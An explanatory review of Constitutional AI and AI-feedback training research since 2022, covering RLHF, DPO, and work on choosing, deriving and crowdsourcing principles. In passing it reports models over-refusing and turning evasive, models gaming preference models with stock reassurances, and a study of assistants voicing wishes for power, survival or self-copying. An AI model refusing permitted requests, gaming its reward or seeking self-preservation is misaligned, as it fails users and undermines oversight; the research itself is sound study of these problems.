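# Constitutional AI and AI feedback in academic research since 2022

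## What Anthropic's 2022 paper did and what it released

Constitutional AI (CAI) is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers. Such training normally relies on people to compare answers and mark the more harmful ones. In CAI, a language model does this instead, using a short list of written principles called the constitution. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in December 2022 and described how the AI company Anthropic had used it to train a chat assistant without any human labels for harm.

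University researchers have since repeated the method, borrowed pieces of it and put it to new uses, mostly on smaller models whose weights anyone can download, and without Anthropic's data or staff. Several of the main papers are joint work with IBM, Toyota Research Institute or Anthropic itself, so the research is not all purely academic. Understanding what these groups kept and replaced requires knowing first the older training recipe, then the details of the original pipeline that modifies it.

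### The recipe that CAI modifies

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it may just keep writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

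The first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect questions with good answers and continue the same next-word training on those examples alone, until the model answers the way the examples do.

SFT needs people to write good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead asks them which of two answers is better, which they find easier. Much the same team described Anthropic's version in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and picked one of two replies at each turn. In ordinary sessions they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In separate "red-teaming" sessions they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and picked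 the more harmful reply. The first round alone produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. The labels were rough, and on a test sample Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These comparisons train a preference model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in a form that for one comparison comes to

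$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.55 if the winner scores higher by 0.3, and to about 0.05 if it scores higher by 3. A gap of 3 in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 3.05, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

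Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the assistant $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training began. KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The preference model's scores are reliable only on text like the text in the comparisons, so without the penalty the assistant can end up producing odd text that happens to score highly.

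### A shortcut that arrived five months later

This last step is expensive and often unstable. It involves several large networks, and the assistant has to generate new text throughout. Anthropic had the engineers for it in 2022, unlike most universities. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids this step. Many academic versions of CAI depend on DPO.

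The trick is algebraic. The best possible solution to the objective above has a known form: it is the frozen model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Let $h(x,y)$ stand for the log-ratio of an answer, which is the logarithm of its probability under the assistant minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen copy. Solving the known form for the score then gives

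$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but it depends only on the prompt. The preference-model loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the assistant itself, with no separate preference model and no reinforcement learning:

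$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)]\big)$$

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$. Training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 compared with the frozen copy, making that answer about 7.4 times as likely, and lowered the log-probability of the rejected answer by 1, making it a little over a third as likely. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and the loss is about 0.55. A preference model whose scores differ by 0.3 has the same loss, because the formula is the same with a log-ratio in place of the score. At the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical, the loss is 0.69.

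One drawback of DPO is that the pairs usually come from an earlier or different model, so the assistant's current responses are not judged. Lambert reports this as one of the reasons researchers suggest for DPO's lower performance ceiling. He also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. Neither loss depends on who picked the winning response, so CAI can use a model's judgments in place of a person's.

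### First stage: the model rewrites its own answers

Anthropic's pipeline begins with a helpful-only model, which the company had trained by RLHF on only the helpfulness comparisons. The model follows instructions, including harmful ones.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which does not exist. The researchers then add a prewritten instruction telling the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last reply. The model writes that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers add a second prewritten instruction to rewrite the reply, and the model strongly advises against the hack and mentions possible legal trouble. They then pair the user's question with the rewritten reply and leave out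 everything in between.

Each principle pairs an instruction to criticise a response with an instruction to rewrite it. Anthropic wrote 16 principles for this stage. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general, while others focus on crime, misogyny, suitability for young children, or whether the response resembles what a caring friend or therapist would say. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way. They also added worked examples to the prompt because the model sometimes mixed up the two steps and wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

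A revised answer has the same format as a first answer, so it can be critiqued and revised again. Anthropic repeated the procedure four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. Later academic work revisited whether the critique is needed.

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, and a base model given a few examples generated another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. Revising the answer to each prompt four times produced about 731,000 harmless answers. To keep the new model useful, Anthropic added 135,296 human-written requests for ordinary help, with two answers to each from the helpful-only model.

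The paper is slightly confusing about which model learns from this material, a detail that anyone copying the method needs. In the abstract, Bai and colleagues describe finetuning "the original model", but in the methods section they specify a pretrained model, meaning a base model. The helpful-only model generates the text, and a base model with no assistant training learns to imitate it.

Crowdworkers found the model from this stage less harmful than the helpful-only model, but also less helpful. They found it both more harmful and less helpful than an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human labels for helpfulness and harm. A group that reproduces only this stage therefore leaves out the more effective half of CAI.

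### Second stage: a judge in place of the crowdworkers

The model from the first stage now writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model, the judge, compares them. (Bai and colleagues call it the feedback model.) For the wifi question, the judge would get the conversation, one principle, the two answers labelled A and B, and an unfinished sentence to be completed with one of the letters. In the standard version the judge is a base model, so it needs no training as an assistant. The researchers use the probability it gives to each letter. If it gives 80% to A, they train the preference model on 0.8, which worked much better than recording a plain win for A.

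This stage uses 16 new principles, with one chosen at random for each comparison. One favours the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another names Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as role models. A few count against replies that are preachy or overreact, and Anthropic added these after trained models scolded too readily. Mixing principles made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one throughout.

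Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs for which they had already decided the better answer, about half of them written to be hard. Larger models were more accurate, and large models improved further when they reasoned in writing before choosing. From the trend, the team expected models somewhat larger than 52 billion parameters to match a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They also ran a version of the whole second stage with written reasoning, using the helpful-only model as judge. The resulting model was slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful than the one trained without written reasoning.

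The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. Anthropic trained a single preference model on the judge's 182,831 verdicts on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. It then trained the first-stage model with reinforcement learning against that preference model, using nearly 1.3 million prompts, to produce the final assistant.

Bai and colleagues named this "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. According to Lambert, people were unsure how RLAIF and Constitutional AI (CAI) were related because both names appeared in the same paper. He suggests treating CAI as the example that started the broader field of RLAIF. Many academic papers now use "RLAIF" for any preference training on labels from a model, with or without a constitution.

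Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. Bai and colleagues write in the abstract that the only human oversight comes through a list of rules or principles, which is fair for harmlessness training but not for the assistant as a whole. People made over two-fifths of the comparisons used to train the preference model. They also wrote nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts and supplied the comparisons used to train the helpful-only model, which wrote all the revisions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that their method relied on human helpfulness labels. They guess that extensive prompting of a base model could make those labels unnecessary, but leave that to future work.

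### The result

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to the ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harm. In live conversations, workers saw replies from two models at every turn and chose one. They made 10,274 choices on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Anthropic converted the choices into Elo scores, which come from chess. A 100-point lead means that a model's reply is chosen about 64% of the time. At any given level of helpfulness, the CAI models were less harmful than the RLHF models.

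That is a strong result for a method that used no human labels for harm, but the workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which put the older assistants at a disadvantage. With too much reinforcement learning, the new models became harsh or ended their replies to hostile prompts with stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They used this wording everywhere because the preference model scored it highly.

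### Why Anthropic wanted it

Bai and colleagues give four motivations, of which saving money is not explicitly one.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" lists scaling supervision first among its motivations. If AI systems match or exceed people at more and more tasks, people will not be able to check all of their work, so the researchers wanted to find out early how much models could help. They say the supervising model must improve in step with the one it supervises and must itself stay aligned with human intentions. They also acknowledge that automating decisions could make those decisions harder to see.

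The second motivation was to end evasive answers, which refuse without giving reasons or engaging with the question. Anthropic's April assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Its crowdworkers had rewarded this evasiveness. The CAI assistant was meant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, as in the wifi example.

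The third goal was transparency. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can read them all and state what a model would learn from them. The constitution's sixteen sentences fit on a page. This makes training more transparent, but only partly, because the final model learns the judge model's interpretation of those sentences, which is no easier to inspect than anything else inside a neural network.

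The fourth was speed. To change what an RLHF assistant treats as harmful, a developer has to commission new labels, whereas with CAI the developer edits the principles and runs the judge again. This also saves money, and the saving has grown since. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 182,831 comparisons would cost about $183,000 or more from people and less than $1,830 from a model. He describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and model labels as consistent, with any bias running through the whole dataset.

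### What a university group could get hold of

Anthropic was fairly generous with text and released none of the models. A group that set out to repeat the work found roughly this:

| Part of the 2022 pipeline | Available? |
|---|---|
| The principles, 16 for each stage | Yes, in the paper and its code repository |
| Worked examples for critiques, revisions and judging | Yes |
| The 438 test comparisons | Yes |
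| Human-written red-team conversations | Yes, from earlier Anthropic releases |
| Human comparisons on helpfulness | Yes, though perhaps not all of them |
| The 52-billion-parameter base model | No |
| The helpful-only model | No |
| The preference models and finished assistants | No, only samples of their answers |
| Crowdworker testing | No, only a description |

The data releases predate CAI. Bai and colleagues had published their helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and promised the harmlessness ones, arguing that such data should be a public good, separate from anything commercial. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) then released 38,961 red-team attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In August 2026, the Indian government data portal AIKosh listed the comparisons on its *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page under the permissive MIT licence.

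Still, the training set probably can't be copied exactly. The CAI paper reports 42,496 human-written red-team prompts, more than the 38,961 attacks, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, more than the total of about 118,000 in the April paper's three rounds. Bai and colleagues don't mention the 140,335 machine-written prompts or the full sets of revisions and verdicts in their description of the repository. A group with a suitable model could generate its own.

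A suitable model was harder to obtain. The first stage needs an assistant that will answer a harmful question and can then criticise its own answer. Bai and colleagues say that any model trained to follow instructions will do, but theirs had learned from a very large number of human comparisons. They also foresaw that outsiders would find the supervised stage easier to adopt, since it does not require an efficient reinforcement-learning system for large models. Until DPO arrived, the need for such a system in the second stage was a reason to carry out only the first.

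In their April experiments, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters worse at other tasks, while models of 13 and 52 billion held steady or improved. They warned that naively extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. Most university groups could afford to train only small models.

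## Writing the principles, or deriving them from data

Choosing the principles is the part of CAI that a university group can study with the least compute, because testing a new principle doesn't require training a model. A researcher can give the principle to a judge model, along with pairs of answers that people have already compared, and see whether it picks the same ones. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had picked their principles ad hoc, and they thought a wider group of people should eventually rewrite them and adapt them to where and how a model would be used.

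Bai and colleagues ran one quantitative experiment on the list itself, varying the number of principles used in the first stage. Longer lists did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. They expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which would give reinforcement learning a wider range of answers to learn from, but they did not measure this. If a long list is no better than a short one, a single principle may be enough.

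### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied five traits that are subtler than a willingness to help with a crime: an assistant saying that it wants power, wants to survive, wants to copy itself, likes taking risks, or has an identity of its own. They wrote four principles against each trait. A 175-billion-parameter base model used these principles to judge pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on its judgements.

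The researchers then had the same judge relabel the same pairs under a constitution whose only principle was to do whatever is best for humanity. Although the abstract describes this as a single principle, they used nine wordings of it and drew one at random for each comparison. One wording has the judge choose the answer that is "less existentially risky for the human race", and another the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Since only the principles changed, any difference between the two preference models must come from them.

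The test had roughly 9,000 questions, most of which ask whether the assistant would say a particular statement and offer one harmless and one risky answer. At 175 billion parameters, the general constitution did almost as well as the specific one on some traits and a little worse on average. Its weakest result was on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer just under 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general constitution did better on ordinary harm. A version trained on a more varied set of 97,706 questions identified the less harmful answer more accurately than a preference model of the same size that Anthropic had trained on human labels.

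Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the general constitution worked on the subtle traits only at the largest size. All the models were trained on the same labels, which the 175-billion-parameter judge had made. The judge had therefore applied the principle well enough, and the smaller preference models failed to learn the pattern from its labels. Some of the traits, such as wanting to keep one's options open, are hard to recognise from wording alone. The smaller models did learn to detect ordinary harm fairly well from the same labels.

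This suggests that a general principle may be good enough for obvious harm but poor for anything subtler if a group is working with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Parameter counts from 2023 are only a rough guide, though, since newer small models are much more capable than older ones of the same size. Answer pairs written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model even produced better trait preference models than pairs written by the 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because the small model's answers were more varied.

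Kundu and colleagues also trained full assistants. When they mixed in human comparisons on helpfulness, crowdworkers found the general-principle assistant nearly as helpful and harmless as a standard CAI assistant. Without those comparisons, it became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both versions also stopped expressing opinions on almost anything, including whether a country should welcome immigrants, although none of the nine wordings mentions opinions.

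That is a small example of how the approach leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" up to the model, which Kundu and colleagues call a potentially huge problem. They expect the model's interpretation to depend on the culture, language and era of the text it learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes this as a trade-off in which a principle covers more cases but becomes vaguer and less predictable in use. Later researchers have still found the short constitutions useful for comparison. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), for example, includes both the nine principles and a one-line version among its baselines.

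### Choosing and wording the principles

Most groups will want a constitution somewhere between one sentence and a long ad hoc list, but training a separate model for every candidate is too expensive. In *C3AI* (2025), a project of the University of Cambridge and Nokia Bell Labs, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues screened the candidates before training.

One team collected 495 candidate statements from Anthropic's constitutions, a public consultation and psychological research on values, and cut them to 185. A language model rewrote each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The team checked the rewrites by hand and found that 88.5% needed no changes. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, then used each of the 185 principles to judge 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two answers, making 333,000 judgments in total.

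On average, the judge picked the same answer as the person 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best principles were not much better than average, and several were close to chance. A principle about caring for the user like a close caregiver matched people's choices 62.5% of the time, and one about caution with medical advice matched them 51.3% of the time. Some of this must be due to the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that may misapply a sensible principle.

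Positively worded principles, which describe what a good answer has, matched human choices more often than negatively worded ones, which describe what to avoid (odds ratio 1.27). Kyrychenko and colleagues read this as "27% more likely", but the ratio applies to odds, so the increase in probability is smaller. For example, if a negative principle matched human choices 55% of the time, a positive one would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about specific behaviour also matched human choices slightly more often than principles about character.

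To shorten the list, the team used exploratory graph analysis, a method from psychological testing. It links principles that lead the judge to similar choices and sorts them into clusters. The team then dropped principles that duplicated others, fit loosely into their cluster or moved between clusters when the conversations were resampled. The process requires no human labels. It reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15.

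They then trained two models from a version of Llama-3-8B, one on labels made with all 58 principles and the other on labels made with the 15. Both used 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data and a simpler relative of DPO. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the starting model scored 0.447, the 58-principle model 0.580 and the 15-principle model 0.679. The 15-principle model was only slightly worse at refusing misuse, scoring 0.688 against 0.700. Both models kept their general knowledge and mathematics scores. This fits what Bai and colleagues saw when they varied the length of their list.

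Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked whether the trained models followed their own constitutions. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. Averaged over all principles, the trained models won only about 46% of the time, so training had made them slightly worse by the standard of their own principles. Eight of the ten best-followed principles were negative, and eight of the ten worst-followed were positive. The principle about medical caution, which hardly matched human choices, was one of the best-followed, with a win rate of 62%. A principle about respecting human rights was among the best matches for people's choices on harmlessness, but the 58-principle model won on it only 34% of the time.

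Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models do better with clear rules about actions than with abstract ideals. This explanation is plausible, and Kundu and colleagues' trouble with small models is consistent with it, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a principle's wording from that of its subject. Most of the negative principles are about caution, while most of the positive ones are about rights, friendliness or benefiting humanity. Training on harmlessness data may make a model more guarded, which would help it on the cautious principles and hurt it on the friendly ones regardless of wording.

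### Recovering principles from people's choices

C3AI still starts from principles that somebody wrote. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices. Given a set of comparisons, their method (ICAI for short) looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same ones. The team, mostly at Cambridge and LMU Munich, writes the objective as

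$$\arg\max_{c}\ \big\{\mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\big\}$$

Here $p_o$ is the list of original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the list of choices that model $M$ makes when its prompt contains constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match. The constitution can have at most $n$ principles, which keeps it readable. Without that limit, a constitution could list every comparison and its answer.

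Nobody can search all possible sentences, so the algorithm approximates the best constitution in five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer. It repeats this for many pairs.
2. **Cluster.** A second model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups similar ones.
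3. **Sample.** The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes near-duplicates.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for the first answer, votes for the second, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that are wrong more often than right or that rarely apply (by default, to fewer than 10% of pairs). It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

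The testing and filtering steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed both, performance fell on every dataset they tried. Removing the steps that deal with duplicates had mixed effects.

Ordinary preference data is a poor test of the method, because a modern language model usually picks the answer people prefer even without a constitution. On AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 comparisons labelled by people, a judge with a constitution did about as well as one simply told to pick the better answer. So Findeis and colleagues also flipped all the labels, making the worse answer count as the right one. Without a constitution, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the flipped labels on new pairs, compared with 66% when it was given a constitution derived from 65 flipped examples. This is good evidence that the constitution carries real information. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better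 than chance with the same constitutions, perhaps because it kept to its usual preferences.

The method has also revealed some biases in human labels. A principle favouring numbered lists agreed with people's choices on 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs where it applied. In a study of two groups of annotators from different regions, the derived constitutions suggested that one group liked concise answers and the other often wanted more detail. That study had only 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same pairs they had used to derive it.

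Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle in such a constitution can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, people may pick longer answers because those answers contain more information, without ever thinking about length. Quite different constitutions can also fit the same data equally well.

### A list of principles does not settle a disagreement

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that even a sensible list of principles from ICAI does not specify how to apply them. The group, from Cambridge and Imperial College London, includes two of the people behind ICAI. They divide the work among three roles. A discoverer proposes principles from the data. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair, voting for answer A, for answer B, or "not applicable". An executor turns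 the votes, or the text of the principles, into one decision. The executor is usually a language model with the whole constitution in its prompt, and researchers cannot see how it weighs one principle against another.

For example, a user asks for a recipe for four people scaled up to six. Answer A is a tidy list with useful cooking tips, but one quantity is wrong. Answer B is a plain paragraph with the right quantities. The constitution has three principles, and their accuracy on earlier pairs is known:

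| Principle | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer concrete, practical detail | 60% | A |
| Prefer a clear list | 58% | A |
| Prefer exact attention to numbers in the request | 75% | B |

With the same three-sentence constitution, majority rule picks A, by two votes to one, while a priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B. The votes can also be weighted by each principle's accuracy. If the principles make their mistakes independently, 60% accuracy amounts to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 58% to about 1.4 to 1, which multiply to roughly 2.1 to 1 in favour of A. The third principle gives 3 to 1 in favour of B, so B wins. Had its accuracy been 65%, its odds would have been about 1.9 to 1, and weighting would have picked A, while the priority rule would still have picked B.

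Anthropic's 2022 method handles this with a soft form of majority voting, although Bai and colleagues did not present it as a solution. They gave their judge model one randomly chosen principle per comparison. With these three principles, it would pick A two times in three, and a preference model trained on many such cases would learn to lean towards A.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters in practice. They tested 18 combinations of three human preference datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models, with up to 30 principles in each constitution. With the same ICAI principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote reached the same decision on 73.4% of new pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

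They also tried to improve the principles. Many of ICAI's were too narrow to be useful, such as preferring the answer with more specific hashtags. The refined method, ICAI+, discards weak candidates early and has a language model rewrite the borderline ones after seeing examples where they worked and failed. The results often have exceptions built in, such as asking for concrete specifics unless the user wanted brevity. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%. The average share of new human choices that each executor recovered was as follows:

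| Executor | ICAI principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

About 65% is not high, but human preference labels are noisy, and no method can recover them perfectly. More interestingly, the judge's lead over a simple majority vote almost disappeared with better principles. Clifford and colleagues think that a judge given vague principles fills the gaps with its own preferences, so part of its accuracy has little to do with the constitution. Findeis and colleagues' results support this, since their judge did about as well on ordinary data without a constitution as with one.

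Decision trees can be read line by line, but they performed poorly, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree tests one yes-or-no condition at a time, and to reproduce a majority vote over $d$ principles (with $d$ odd) it needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, while a priority rule needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore behave like a priority rule and leave most of the votes uncounted.

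The results also depend on which model does the annotating. When two different models agreed that an ICAI principle applied to a pair, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with ICAI+ principles. The same model run twice on the ICAI principles agreed with its earlier votes 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues reasonably conclude that models interpret the same words differently, but inconsistency within a single model accounts for more of the disagreement. A model changes its own vote in about one case in five, and switching to another model adds about eight percentage points.

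Different models can also derive very different principles from the same data. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, principles found by DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini led to similar accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%). DeepSeek's list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included giving practical cashflow advice. A reader who saw only one list could easily form a confident but mistaken idea of what the annotators wanted.

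Publishing the constitution is therefore not enough to make CAI labels reproducible. Another group would also need the same judge, the same prompt and the same way of combining principles. Checking reproducibility before training is cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the model calls behind their published results cost about $250.

### Letting a small model find its own principles

ICAI relies mainly on large commercial models to propose principles. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) instead has the model being trained propose them. The paper comes from IBM Research, but its models (Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all already trained as assistants) are of the size that universities use.

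The STaPLe method alternates between finding principles and learning to use them. The model first answers a prompt. It then receives a good reference answer as a hint and generates several principles, such as directness, that would improve its first attempt. For each principle, it criticises and rewrites the attempt without seeing the reference. A program scores the first attempt and each rewrite by how much their wording overlaps with the reference. It keeps the highest-scoring rewrite if that rewrite beats the first attempt, and otherwise discards the example.

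The model then trains on the sequence of prompt, first attempt, principle and rewrite. This sequence omits the critique and the reference answer, so the model has to learn to name a suitable principle without a hint. The researchers ran this cycle four times, with 50,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 in each later one. Because the process generates thousands of principles, they also tried grouping similar ones and replacing each with the most central member of its group. This produces a constitution short enough to read, and by the fourth round it was about half its original length.

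The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The win rates were:

| Model | Before training | Trained on rewrites only | STaPLe | STaPLe with grouped principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 39.9% |

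The models in the second column of results trained on the improved answers without the principles that led to them, and they made most of the gains. Having the model state a principle added another 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Grouping the principles to make them easier to read barely lowered the results and sometimes improved them.

These are principles for writing better answers, though, and Ramji and colleagues' main tests measured general quality and how well answers followed principles, but not harm. The method also needs a reference answer for every prompt. For much of the data, this was the preferred answer from an existing comparison, so the method still relies on earlier judgments of quality. Ramji and colleagues recommend that people review the principles after each round of discovery, in case the model settles on harmful ones.

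### Borrowing principles from criminal law

Other researchers have looked for principles with some public authority. Some have asked the public to vote on them. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the company JustAI and the engineering school INSA Rouen, takes its principles from the French Penal Code. The team reasons that a law is more specific than "do what's best for humanity" and doesn't have to be written from scratch.

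They picked articles on five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and the abuse of vulnerable people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts each user prompt into one or more themes. The model under test answers the prompt, then receives the relevant articles. For a request involving a professional secret, these would include Article 226-13, under which someone who reveals confidential information entrusted to them through their job can get a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The model then critiques its answer by checking whether it could lead to a violation of any of the articles, and rewrites it, citing the law where that is useful. The whole process takes place while the model is answering, with no training afterwards.

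For comparison, Delage and colleagues ran four rounds of Anthropic's critique and revision, also without training. They used 1,000 prompts from a collection designed to get around safety training. GPT-5 judged the following shares of answers to be harmful:

| Model | Original answer | After Anthropic's procedure | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
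| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a second judge, gave higher figures in every case, but the ranking was the same. Statutory AI also took less than half as long per prompt, because it needs only one round.

It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the law. Statutory AI chooses its articles to fit the prompt, while Anthropic's procedure draws principles at random, so a prompt about fraud may get a principle about misogyny. Statutory AI's rewriting instruction was also stricter, ruling out anything that might encourage harm even in fiction, a common disguise for harmful requests. A fairer test would give both methods the same instruction and replace the articles with plain labels such as "fraud". Delage and colleagues say that early evidence favours the full articles, particularly for weaker models, but they give no figures.

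Criminal law also leaves gaps. Early versions of the rewritten answers sounded stern and cold, and the researchers had to add a request for empathy. The five themes cover about 80% of the prompt collection and leave out topics such as false claims about history and sexually explicit content. The 1,000 test prompts all fell within the five themes, so the comparison covers only requests for which the researchers had already found a suitable law.

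## Asking the public for the principles

A criminal code has public authority but wasn't written for chatbots. A more direct way to get principles with some public backing is to ask people how an AI system should behave and then train a model on their answers. Anthropic, a company rather than a university, was the first to do this at scale, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say the resulting model is, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

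### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company's tools did not allow it. A screening question removed anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because pilots without the filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, citing a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but that leaves a large minority who might not have passed the screening.

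Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They could not discuss the statements with each other. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements because people in pilots without any had been confused about what to propose. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Others were deliberately contentious, such as the statement that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. Each person had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

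The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and garbled statements, as well as requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. They reworded some of the statements they wanted to keep, and ended up with 275.

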